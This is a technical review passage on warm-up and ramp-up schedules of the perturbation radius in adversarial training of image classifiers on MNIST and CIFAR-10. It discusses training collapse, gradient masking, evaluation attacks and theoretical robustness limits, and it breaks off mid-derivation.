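# Warm-up and ramp-up schedules for adversarial training with large perturbation radii

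## Perturbation radius, adversarial training and the shape of a radius schedule

Adversarial training aims to make neural networks resistant to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. It generates such inputs during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. The perturbation radius ε limits how far the attacker may move each input. Training usually goes well when ε is small, but when ε is large it often stalls, and sometimes the network ends up giving every input the same label. Since at least 2018, researchers have tried to avoid this by starting with a small or zero radius and increasing it during training. A radius schedule is a rule that sets the radius for each epoch (one pass through the training data).

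Judging whether these schedules work is difficult because a radius that is modest on one dataset can make the images in another unrecognizable, and because researchers use the word "failure" for very different outcomes.

### Adversarial examples and their distance from the original

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to an ordinary one but that the network gets wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single-step attack on each image.

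For images, most researchers measure closeness with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a radius of 0.1 lets the attacker independently lighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of that range. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels. Radii in the two norms are not directly comparable, and any radius given below without a norm is in $\ell_\infty$.

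Real attackers do not keep to such limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this model of the attacker highly limited but defend it as precise and useful, because a network that fails against such an attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label and δ for the attacker's change. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial training looks for weights that solve

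$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed input change that increases the loss most for fixed weights. The trainer then chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average, which is the outer minimization. At ε = 0 the problem reduces to ordinary training, so the radius controls where training falls between ordinary and robust.

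Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. One step of training then runs as follows:

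1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Shift each image to a random point within the radius.
3. Apply the PGD update a fixed number of times, leaving the weights alone.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little way downhill.

Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 within a radius of 0.3 for handwritten digits, and 7 steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255 for small colour photographs. The second setting needs eight gradient computations per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

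Step 4 may not make progress on the min-max problem, because the worst δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem guarantees progress if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. The case for the method is therefore experimental. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily in both of the paper's main runs, but those runs used radii of 0.3 and 8/255 and do not show that the method works at larger radii.

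Both runs also kept ε fixed throughout training at the target radius, the radius at which the finished network is meant to be robust. This is called fixed-radius training, and it is the baseline that a schedule has to beat.

### What counts as large

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of subjects such as frogs and deer. The usual radii are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10.

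Accuracy already differs widely at these radii. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and radius. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy against their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, they reached 87.3% and 45.8% with a radius almost ten times smaller.

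One way to judge whether a radius is large is by its effect on what people see. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) treat perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible. At 16/255, some attacked images look unchanged and others begin to resemble another class. At 32/255, the changes are obvious and often alter the label a person would give, so Addepalli and colleagues see no practical point in robustness at that radius. By this standard, "large" starts at about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and somewhere above 0.3 on MNIST.

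Distances between images give a second way to judge the size of ε. If two images with different labels are a distance d apart, an attacker can move both to the same point once ε reaches d/2, and no classifier can then get both right. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest such distance of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, in samples of 10,000 images each. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found a closer pair in the CIFAR-10 training set, at 0.212. Half the smallest reported distance is 0.44 for MNIST and 0.106, or 27/255, for CIFAR-10.

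At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST or 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the perturbation balls around measured images with different labels do not overlap, so some function classifies all of these images correctly throughout the radius. This does not show that a network of a given size can represent the function, that gradient descent can find it, or that it would do well on new images. The margin on MNIST is also small, and the full dataset may contain a closer pair than the sample did.

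Addepalli and colleagues also point out that an attack on a robust network at 16/255 can make a frog look partly like a deer while the image is still labeled a frog for training, a problem that pixel distances don't capture. They blame this conflict for the loss of clean accuracy when training at 16/255. When they doubled the radius for PGD training from 8/255 to 16/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, though robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7% under a strong gradient-based attack.

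For TRADES, a variant that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, the same increase in training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 75.3%. More surprisingly, it also lowered robust accuracy at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%. A harder task cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights from the 8/255 run did better on the same test. A problem in the loss or in the search for weights must have contributed too. A schedule changes how training reaches the final objective but not the objective itself, so it may help with a bad search but is unlikely to help much with conflicting labels.

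### The ceiling at 0.5

Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. An attacker with a radius of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must give that square one label, so every image with a different label counts as an error. With ten equally common classes, no method can exceed 10% robust accuracy, which is what guessing achieves. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the corresponding cap of 50% for two classes.

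By this argument, at least one published result overstated a network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing only with a single-step attack. The grey square would have fooled that network on most images, but the attack did not find it.

At a radius of 0.5 or more, a constant classifier (a network that gives the same output for every input) is also the best that training could produce. Collapse to a constant classifier therefore needs another explanation only when the radius is below 0.5.

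### Three outcomes that go by the name of failure

Adversarial training sometimes fails to reduce the loss at all. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and no attack can raise it because the output doesn't depend on the input. Training can get stuck at that value, as it does in some MNIST runs with radii above 0.3. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks learn to predict one fixed class when trained against PGD, although the same networks could learn to classify accurately when trained on clean images. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) tracked the first 2,000 weight updates on CIFAR-10 and found that at large radii the gradients were small and the weights stayed near their starting point. This failure is easy to spot because accuracy is at chance level.

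In other runs the loss does fall, but it falls late or leads to a worse solution than another procedure finds with the same network and data. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks pretrained on large image collections for new tasks. In one fixed-radius run at 4/255, on photographs of car models, accuracy on held-out images did not pass 5% until about epoch 25 of 50. They call a disappointing final result "suboptimal transfer". Identifying it requires a comparison run, and the conclusion can depend on the measure, since one network may have better clean accuracy and the other better robust accuracy.

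A network can appear robust but fail against a well-designed attack. The usual cause is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adopts the definition that a defence masks gradients when it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Harmful inputs still exist within the radius, but gradient-based attacks do not find them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and broke six completely and the seventh in part. They did not find it in the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, but weaker forms of adversarial training can produce it by accident, particularly those that train against a single-step attack.

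Robust accuracy is thus only as good as the attack behind it, and four attacks recur in this field:

- PGD, with more steps and restarts than in training, is the standard test.
- AutoPGD is a version of PGD that begins with a step of 2ε and, when progress stalls, halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random positions, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients at all, so gradient masking does not affect it.
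- AutoAttack runs two forms of AutoPGD, Square Attack and one further attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced the gradient-free method in *Square Attack*. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoPGD and AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attributed the weakness of plain PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence at radius 0.3 fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The networks of Mądry and colleagues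 retained robust accuracies of 88.5% on MNIST and 44.0% on CIFAR-10.

An attack that can use gradients should beat one that cannot, and Carlini and colleagues take the reverse as strong evidence of gradient masking. The reverse occurs in the MNIST results of Liu and colleagues at radius 0.4. Their fixed-radius network misclassified 8.6% of test images under the PGD attack used in training, 15.2% under AutoPGD and 19.6% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Networks they trained with a schedule showed a gap of similar size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Square Attack was weaker than PGD, as expected. A result at a large radius that rests on PGD alone therefore deserves some suspicion, with or without a schedule. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and guaranteeing a lower limit requires provable bounds.

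### The schedule as a formula

Ngnawé and colleagues write the schedule in a form that covers most of the variants. With ε* for the target radius and t for the epoch,

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[4pt] \varepsilon^{*}\,\dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[8pt] \varepsilon^{*} & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

Training uses clean images until epoch T₁. The radius then increases linearly until it reaches the target at T₂, where it stays for the rest of the run. The schedule applies only to the training attack, and the final test uses the target radius.

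In their main experiments, training lasts 50 epochs, with T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, values they chose from the course of earlier runs. About the first quarter of training is clean, the radius grows over the next half, and the last quarter runs at the target radius. With a target of 8/255, the radius at epoch 20 has been growing for 8 of its 25 epochs, so it is 8/25 = 0.32 of the target, or 2.56/255 (about 0.010). Each further epoch of growth adds 0.32/255. Skipping a seven-step attack during the 12 clean epochs also cuts the number of gradient computations by about a fifth.

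Setting T₁ = T₂ = 0 gives fixed-radius training. If T₁ = 0 and T₂ > 0, the radius grows from the start of training, with no clean phase. If T₁ = T₂ > 0, there is no growth phase, and the radius jumps from zero to the target between one epoch and the next.

Some schedules increase the radius along a curve or start above zero. Liu and colleagues tried both a cosine and a linear schedule. If both rise from zero to the target over the same period, the cosine schedule reaches 15% of the target after a quarter of the time, compared with 25% for the linear one. The two meet halfway, and the cosine curve flattens again near the end. Addepalli and colleagues hold the radius at a quarter of the target for the first quarter of training, then increase it linearly until it reaches the target at the last epoch. They argue that the constant start builds robustness faster and that the later growth keeps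 training stable.

Researchers use the term "warm-up" differently. Liu and colleagues use it for the growth of the radius. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, use it for the clean phase and the growth together, and note that some earlier work calls this "ramp-up". Others use "warm-up" only for the clean phase. Below, warm-up means the opening phase on clean data, and ramp-up means the growth of the radius from zero to the target.

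## Handwritten digits at radii above 0.3

Mądry and colleagues released their MNIST network and invited other researchers to break it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) objected that this limit is a poor measure of visible change, because a large change to a few pixels can be less visible than a moderate change to all of them. In a side experiment, they retrained the network at larger radii to find out how large a perturbation the defence could handle.

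### Ten radii with one recipe

Sharma and Chen ran fixed-radius training at every radius from 0.1 to 1.0 in increments of 0.1. Their attack was PGD with 40 steps of size 2ε/40, which together are enough for any pixel to cross the whole allowed range. They tested each network on clean images and against the attack used in its training.

| Radius in training and test | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
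|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.53% | 99.38% |
| 0.2 | 92.65% | 99.00% |
| 0.3 | 91.14% | 98.16% |
| 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.8 to 1.0 | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 0.7 | 10.28% | 10.28% |

Robust accuracy declines slowly up to 0.3 and then drops 80 percentage points in one step. The exact figures after the drop match those of networks that give every image the same label. Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, 1,135 show a 1 and 1,028 show a 7, so a network that always answers "1" scores 11.35% and one that always answers "7" scores 10.28%.

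The match between clean and robust accuracy also suggests that the network's output does not depend on the input. A poor network whose answers still depended on the image might also score about 10% on clean images, but a 40-step attack at radius 0.4 would turn many of its few correct answers into wrong ones and push the score towards zero. Here the attack changed none of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which every unit in some layer outputs zero for every training image, so the later layers receive no information about the image.

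Only the result at 0.4 needs explaining. At radii of 0.5 and above, the grey-square argument shows that no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed the share of the most common digit, which is 11.35% on this test set. Training reached that limit at every radius tested in this range except 0.7, where the network settled on a less common digit.

Sharma and Chen concluded that 0.3 was the largest radius at which this network could be trained, and found this understandable because larger distortions are clearly visible. But a visible distortion need not hide the digit, and Liu and colleagues trained at a fixed radius of 0.4, as the previous section noted. So did *MMA Training* (2018), which proposes picking a separate training radius for each image and compares this method with ordinary PGD training. Its fixed-radius network reached 96.64% clean accuracy at 0.4 and did not collapse until 0.45,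 where it scored 11.35% on every test. The largest workable radius evidently depends on the training recipe, and Sharma and Chen tried only one recipe and no radius between 0.3 and 0.4.

### A training loss that does not fall

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 30 epochs at each of several fixed radii, using PGD with steps of 0.05. At radii up to about 0.35, the loss on attacked training images fell. Above that, it did not fall enough for the network to learn. Poor generalization cannot be the reason, since the loss was measured on training images. Either the optimizer failed to find good weights or none existed.

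They first tried to rescue training at 0.4 by changing the recipe:

- a different random initialization, which scales the starting weights to the size of each layer;
- plain gradient descent, with and without momentum, and the Adam optimizer, each at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001;
- batch sizes from 16 to 10,000 images;
- ResNet-18, a much larger network, with the same range of optimizers;
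- other step sizes and numbers of steps for the PGD attack.

None of these made training work. The larger network's failure matters most, because Mądry and colleagues had found that it was small networks that collapsed under PGD training. At a radius of 0.4, extra capacity did not fix the problem.

Shaeiri and colleagues mostly changed one setting at a time, though. *MMA Training* and Liu and colleagues both report successful training at a fixed radius of 0.4, so some combination of settings does work. Those experiments used different networks and attacks, so comparing them with this one does not show which setting made the difference, although Liu and colleagues found that the learning rate matters a great deal at this radius.

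The loss did fall when Shaeiri and colleagues replaced PGD with a single-step attack. The network then trained at 0.4 without trouble, but its robustness came from gradient masking. A falling training loss at a large radius is weak evidence of success, because it may only mean that the attack has stopped finding harmful inputs.

### Restarting from a network trained at 0.3

Training at 0.4 worked when Shaeiri and colleagues started from the weights of a network already adversarially trained at 0.3. They trained for five more epochs, and the loss fell quickly. Going from 0.35 to 0.45 also worked. The same small network therefore had good weights for 0.4, and the optimizer could reach them from a robust starting point.

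Weights from ordinary training on clean images did not help. A clean warm-up followed by a jump to the full radius is much the same procedure, so this result suggests that such a schedule would fail on MNIST at 0.4 and that the useful preparation is training at an intermediate radius. The experiment does not show whether a clean phase helps when the radius then grows gradually.

To see why the starting point mattered, Shaeiri and colleagues drew a straight line in weight space from the initial weights $\theta_0$ to the final weights $\theta_1$ and computed the loss on attacked images at points along it:

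$$\ell_\varepsilon(\alpha)=\ell_\varepsilon\big((1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

For a random start and a small radius, the loss was convex along the straight line from the starting weights to the solution, so gradient descent had no hump to climb. As the radius grew to 0.4, the curve stopped being convex. When training started from the weights trained at 0.3, the curve was close to convex again. The loss measured at the old radius of 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, which suggests that training moved through weights that were already robust at 0.3. This fits the short training time of five epochs. The evidence is only suggestive, because an optimizer does not travel in a straight line and a hump on one line does not mean that every route is blocked.

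### Raising the radius by 0.01 per epoch

If training at one intermediate radius helps, many small increases might replace the separate first run. Shaeiri and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a method they call iterative adversarial training, which starts at radius zero and adds 0.01 after each epoch. In the notation of the previous section, this is a ramp-up with no clean warm-up, T₁ = 0, and T₂ = 40 for a target radius of 0.4. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) had already used a similar schedule in training for provable robustness. Its MNIST runs that got stuck at radius 0.1 all converged when the radius grew from 0.05 to 0.1 over the first half of training.

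The ramp-up need not take more computation than fixed-radius training. Shaeiri and colleagues set the number of attack steps in proportion to the radius, with 20 steps at 0.4. If they followed this rule during the ramp-up, each training image went through about 410 attack steps over 40 epochs, compared with 600 over 30 epochs at a fixed radius of 0.4.

One suggested way to choose the target radius, when nobody knows in advance how far training can go, is to increase the radius during training and stop when the loss on attacked images, which had been rising slowly, suddenly jumps.

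Both methods gave high accuracy at 0.4 under a PGD attack with 200 steps and a smaller step size than in training.

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% |
| Trained at 0.3, then restarted at 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% |
| Ramp-up from 0 to 0.4 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

The gap between 15% and 91% is weak evidence about schedules because the baseline network was trained only on attacks of up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues had already shown that accuracy on MNIST drops sharply just beyond the training radius, and Shaeiri and colleagues acknowledge that such a network should not be expected to resist larger attacks. In *MMA Training*, a network trained at 0.3 did even worse, falling from 91.76% at 0.3 to 0.22% at 0.4. The proper comparison is with fixed-radius training at 0.4, which failed altogether in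 Shaeiri and colleagues' experiments.

*MMA Training* compares ramp-up with fixed-radius training, using a recipe for which fixed-radius training works at a radius of 0.4. The ramp-up increases the radius linearly from zero to the target over 50 epochs. The paper measures robustness with two tests. The first uses PGD on the network itself. The second adds transfer attacks, which are adversarial images built to fool other networks, and counts an image as robust only if every attack fails.

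| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.4, PGD only | Robust accuracy at 0.4, with transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 96.64% | 85.02% | 77.47% |
| Ramp-up to 0.4 | 98.98% | 89.89% | 78.96% |
| Fixed at 0.45 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Ramp-up to 0.45 | 98.89% | 90.60% | 87.28% |

At 0.4, the ramp-up improves clean accuracy by 2.3 points and robust accuracy by only 1.5 points in the harder test. Liu and colleagues found a similarly modest gain at the same radius, where a schedule reduced the error under Square Attack by 2.5 to 2.8 points, several times the spread between repeated runs. At 0.45, the network learns nothing without the ramp-up. So the benefit of a schedule on MNIST is small until the radius is too large for fixed-radius training to work.

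The network trained to 0.45 also did better at 0.4 than the one trained to 0.4, by more than eight points in the harder test. Because accuracy drops sharply just past the training radius, it seems sensible to train slightly beyond the radius that matters. *MMA Training* does not report MNIST accuracy at 0.45.

The second table also casts doubt on the 90% and 91% that Shaeiri and colleagues report, because transfer attacks lowered the similar figure for the ramp-up to 0.4 by 11 points. Shaeiri and colleagues tried transferred images and a gradient-free attack without finding a weakness, but they ran the gradient-free attack at its default settings and concede that it needed more tuning. The true figure could well be nearer 80%.

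Another of their results looks even less credible. Under $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 5, their network for 0.4 kept about 60% accuracy, twice that of the network trained at 0.3. In *MMA Training*, even the networks trained specifically against $\ell_2$ attacks kept at most 12.2% at the smaller radius of 4. A weak attack is the most likely explanation for the 60%.

### The same methods on CIFAR-10

Shaeiri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on colour photographs for 150 epochs. Fixed-radius training stalled above roughly 16/255. They then took a network trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255 or 32/255.

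| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Robust accuracy at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| Restarted at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Restarted at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The restart at 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised robust accuracy at that radius by 14 points. It even did slightly better than the baseline at 8/255. The baseline was again trained at a smaller radius, so the table does not show that restarting beats fixed-radius training at 16/255. That comparison matters here because 16/255 is at the edge of the range where their fixed-radius training still worked, and Addepalli and colleagues trained at 16/255 from the first step with some success.

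At 32/255, the restart made the loss fall, which fixed-radius training could not do. But the resulting network is of little use, because it gets two thirds of clean images wrong and its robust accuracy is six points above chance. Perturbations of this size often change what a person sees, so part of the difficulty lies in the labels. Shaeiri and colleagues did not run stronger attacks on their CIFAR-10 networks because robust accuracy was already low, but a slightly better attack could remove most of the six-point lead over chance.

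Shaeiri and colleagues tried several gradual schedules on CIFAR-10, including linear and exponential growth, but every network either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted the training data. They give no figures or settings for these runs, so the failure is hard to interpret. Linear growth reached 24/255 on CIFAR-10 in *MMA Training*, so gradual schedules do not always fail on this dataset. The failed runs show that a schedule that works on MNIST may need considerable adjustment on other datasets, and that restarting from a finished robust network can be easier to get right.

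### A network that seemed robust at 0.5

Shaeiri and colleagues then restarted from 0.3 with a target of 0.5, a radius at which robustness is impossible. Training appeared to succeed. They tested the network with progressively better attacks:

| Attack at radius 0.5 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as in training, 25 steps of 0.05 | 80% |
| PGD with 1,000 steps of 0.01 | 30% |
| PGD with 2,000 steps along the raw gradient | 14–20% |
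| Ceiling set by the grey square | 11.35% |

The last of the three attacks drops the sign function from the PGD update, so each pixel moves in proportion to its effect on the loss. Shaeiri and colleagues multiplied the gradient by 50,000, presumably because it was tiny, as is common with gradient masking. Even this attack left accuracy above the ceiling, so it missed adversarial images that must exist.

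Before trying the finer attacks, they had put the network through a long list of recommended checks, and it passed them all. PGD did more damage than a single-step attack. Accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew and reached zero when the attack had no limit. Neither ten random restarts nor attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn made any real difference. Adversarial images transferred from other networks and the gradient-free attack did no better than PGD.

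Two of these checks show how a false result can pass testing. One ran PGD with 2,000 steps, which barely lowered accuracy because the step size was still 0.05. The attack succeeded when the step size was reduced, so adding steps alone is not an adequate test. The other was a brute-force search that tried 100 million random perturbations per image, each moving every pixel up or down by the full radius. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which allows about $10^{236}$ such patterns, so a random search has practically no chance of finding the one that lightens every black pixel and darkens every white one.

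The cause was the training attack: the first network had learned to defeat one coarse version of PGD. When Shaeiri and colleagues repeated the restart with a finer attack, using 200 steps of 0.005, the final training loss rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and robust accuracy under that attack was 30% instead of 80%. They believe that an accurate enough attack would make training at 0.5 fail completely, as it should.

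Claims of robustness at a large radius should therefore be tested, most simply by comparing the reported score with the highest score any classifier could achieve at that radius. This comparison would have shown that the 80% figure was too high, without a better attack. The ceiling can also help check whether an attack is strong enough at smaller radii. If a network trained for 0.4 still scores well above the 11.35% ceiling at 0.5, the attack is too weak to trust at 0.4 either.

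The evaluation should also vary the attack's step size and use of the gradient, as well as its number of steps. Neither finer steps nor the raw gradient noticeably lowered the accuracy of the 0.4 network. Its loss also looked smooth in plots around test images, while the loss of the 0.5 network showed the sudden jumps typical of gradient masking. But the results of Liu and colleagues and of *MMA Training* show that networks at 0.4 can lose around ten points to Square Attack or transfer attacks after holding up against PGD, so the evaluation should include strong versions of both.

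### A theoretical limit on the radius

Shaeiri and colleagues also ask how large a radius the best possible classifier could tolerate, given full knowledge of the data. They prove that finding this classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known, so they solve the problem for simple artificial data.

In their Bernoulli model there are two equally common classes, each with a template of pixels that are either −1 or +1. To generate an image, one copies the template of its class and flips each pixel independently with probability 1/2 − t. The best classifier for clean images picks the template with fewer mismatches. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the best classifier first replaces every pixel with its sign and then does the same. A change smaller than 1 cannot carry a pixel from −1 or +1 across zero, so this rounding recovers the original image exactly. The lowest possible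 error under attack is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon=\begin{cases}R_0 & \varepsilon<1\\ \tfrac12 & \varepsilon\ge 1,\end{cases}$$

where $R_0$ is the lowest possible error on clean images. At ε = 1 the attacker can set every pixel to zero, the equivalent of the grey square. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.5.

Suppose the two templates differ in three pixels and each pixel keeps its value with probability 0.8. The classifier errs when at least two of the three pixels flip, which happens 10.4% of the time. Its error rate is therefore 10.4% at every radius below the limit, and 50% at the limit and above.

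This sudden change comes from the two-valued pixels. Shaeiri and colleagues also solve a model in which each class is a spherical Gaussian and the attack is bounded in $\ell_2$ norm. In that model, the lowest achievable error grows steadily with the radius and reaches 50% at half the distance between the two centres. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2.3% without an attack and 15.9% at a radius of one standard deviation.

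MNIST resembles the Bernoulli model because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and robust networks use this. In the first layer of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3, only 3 of 32 filters were active, and each compared single pixels with a threshold. Rounding also works without adversarial training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) rounded the inputs of an ordinary MNIST network to black or white and reports at most 11.4% error under an iterative attack, which makes it about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network.

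But real digits also have grey edges, and a pixel at 0.6 needs a change of just over 0.1 to round the other way. The limit of 0.5 is therefore optimistic for MNIST. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found two training images of different digits only 0.737 apart, closer than the 0.88 found in the sample of 10,000 images. Above a radius of about 0.37, then, no classifier can get every training image right under attack. Such close pairs cannot explain why training stalled above about 0.35 in the experiments of Shaeiri and colleagues, because their restarted and ramped networks learned at 0.4 from the same data. At that radius, suitable weights existed but the optimizer failed to find them in the runs that stalled.

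## Why large radii slow or stop the optimizer

Liu and colleagues give the most detailed account of why the optimizer can miss good weights at large radii. They examine how the loss landscape (the training loss as a function of the network's weights) changes with the radius, first in models simple enough for proofs and then in trained networks. Finally, they test ramp-up schedules as a remedy.

### An example with one weight

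Their simplest model has one input, x = 1, one weight θ and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The loss falls as θ decreases, so ordinary training keeps making θ more negative. At θ = 0 the model is a constant classifier with a loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

An attacker with radius ε can replace x with any number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The largest input does most damage when θ is positive, and the smallest when θ is negative. The adversarial loss is therefore

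$$g_\varepsilon(\theta)=\begin{cases}\log\big(1+e^{(1+\varepsilon)\theta}\big) & \theta\ge 0\\[4pt] \log\big(1+e^{(1-\varepsilon)\theta}\big) & \theta<0,\end{cases}$$

and its slopes on the two sides of zero are (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2.

| Radius | Slope just left of zero | Slope just right of zero | Loss at θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |

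At a radius of 0.6, the loss still falls as θ becomes negative, but at first only 40% as fast as without an attack. At 1.2, the loss rises in both directions from zero, so θ = 0 minimizes it. The change happens at ε = 1, where the attacker can turn the input into zero, the one-dimensional version of turning every image into a grey square.

The slopes on either side of zero differ by ε, so the kink there gets sharper as the radius grows. Near a smooth minimum, the gradient shrinks as the weight gets closer, so gradient descent slows down by itself. But at a radius of 1.2, the slope stays near 1.1 on one side of the kink and −0.1 on the other, however close θ is to zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, a slightly positive θ jumps about 0.11 to the left, moves back by 0.01 per step, crosses zero and jumps again. A lower learning rate makes the jumps smaller but does not stop them.

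### Linear classifiers

Liu and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers with at least three classes, where each class's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. As the radius grows, the origin is the best point along more and more directions in weight space. Beyond some finite radius, this holds for every direction, so the optimal classifier has all-zero weights and gives every input the same output.

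Once the radius is large enough for the attacker to set every input value to zero, no weights can have a lower loss than all-zero weights. Zero inputs give all K classes a score of zero and a loss of ln K, whatever the weights are, and all-zero weights have the same loss on any input.

For two equally common classes, a short calculation gives the exact threshold. Label the classes y = +1 and y = −1, use the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and let m be the average of yx over the training set, which is half the difference between the two average images. At the origin, the slope of the adversarial loss in the direction w is

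$$\tfrac12\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - w\cdot m\big).$$

This is nonnegative in every direction exactly when ε is at least the largest entry of m in absolute value. If the two average images differ by at most 0.6 in any pixel, a linear classifier does best by ignoring its input at any radius of 0.3 or more. A nonlinear classifier may still do well at that radius, for example by rounding pixels to black or white. Collapse at a radius below 0.5 can therefore be optimal for a linear model, but need not be for a deep network.

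Liu and colleagues also show that, for two classes, the curvature of the adversarial loss grows with the radius in every direction, as long as a linear classifier can separate all the attacked examples. If s is the amount by which an example's margin exceeds the radius, the example adds curvature in proportion to $e^{s}/(1+e^{s})^2$. This factor rises from 0.105 at s = 2 to 0.197 at s = 1 and peaks at 0.25 at s = 0. A larger radius lowers s for every example, which increases the curvature. The proof fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, so it doesn't cover changes in curvature caused by changes in that length.

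These proofs rely on convexity, which deep networks lack, and Liu and colleagues say that the linear theorem does not carry over to them. They still use the theorem as a reason to study the start of training, because common initialization methods place the weights close to zero.

### Gradient scattering

For deep networks, Liu and colleagues assume that the clean loss is smooth. Its gradient with respect to the weights may change at a rate of at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ as the weights move, and at most $L_{\theta x}$ as the input moves. They then show that the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ satisfies

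$$\big\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\big\|\;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| \;+\; 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

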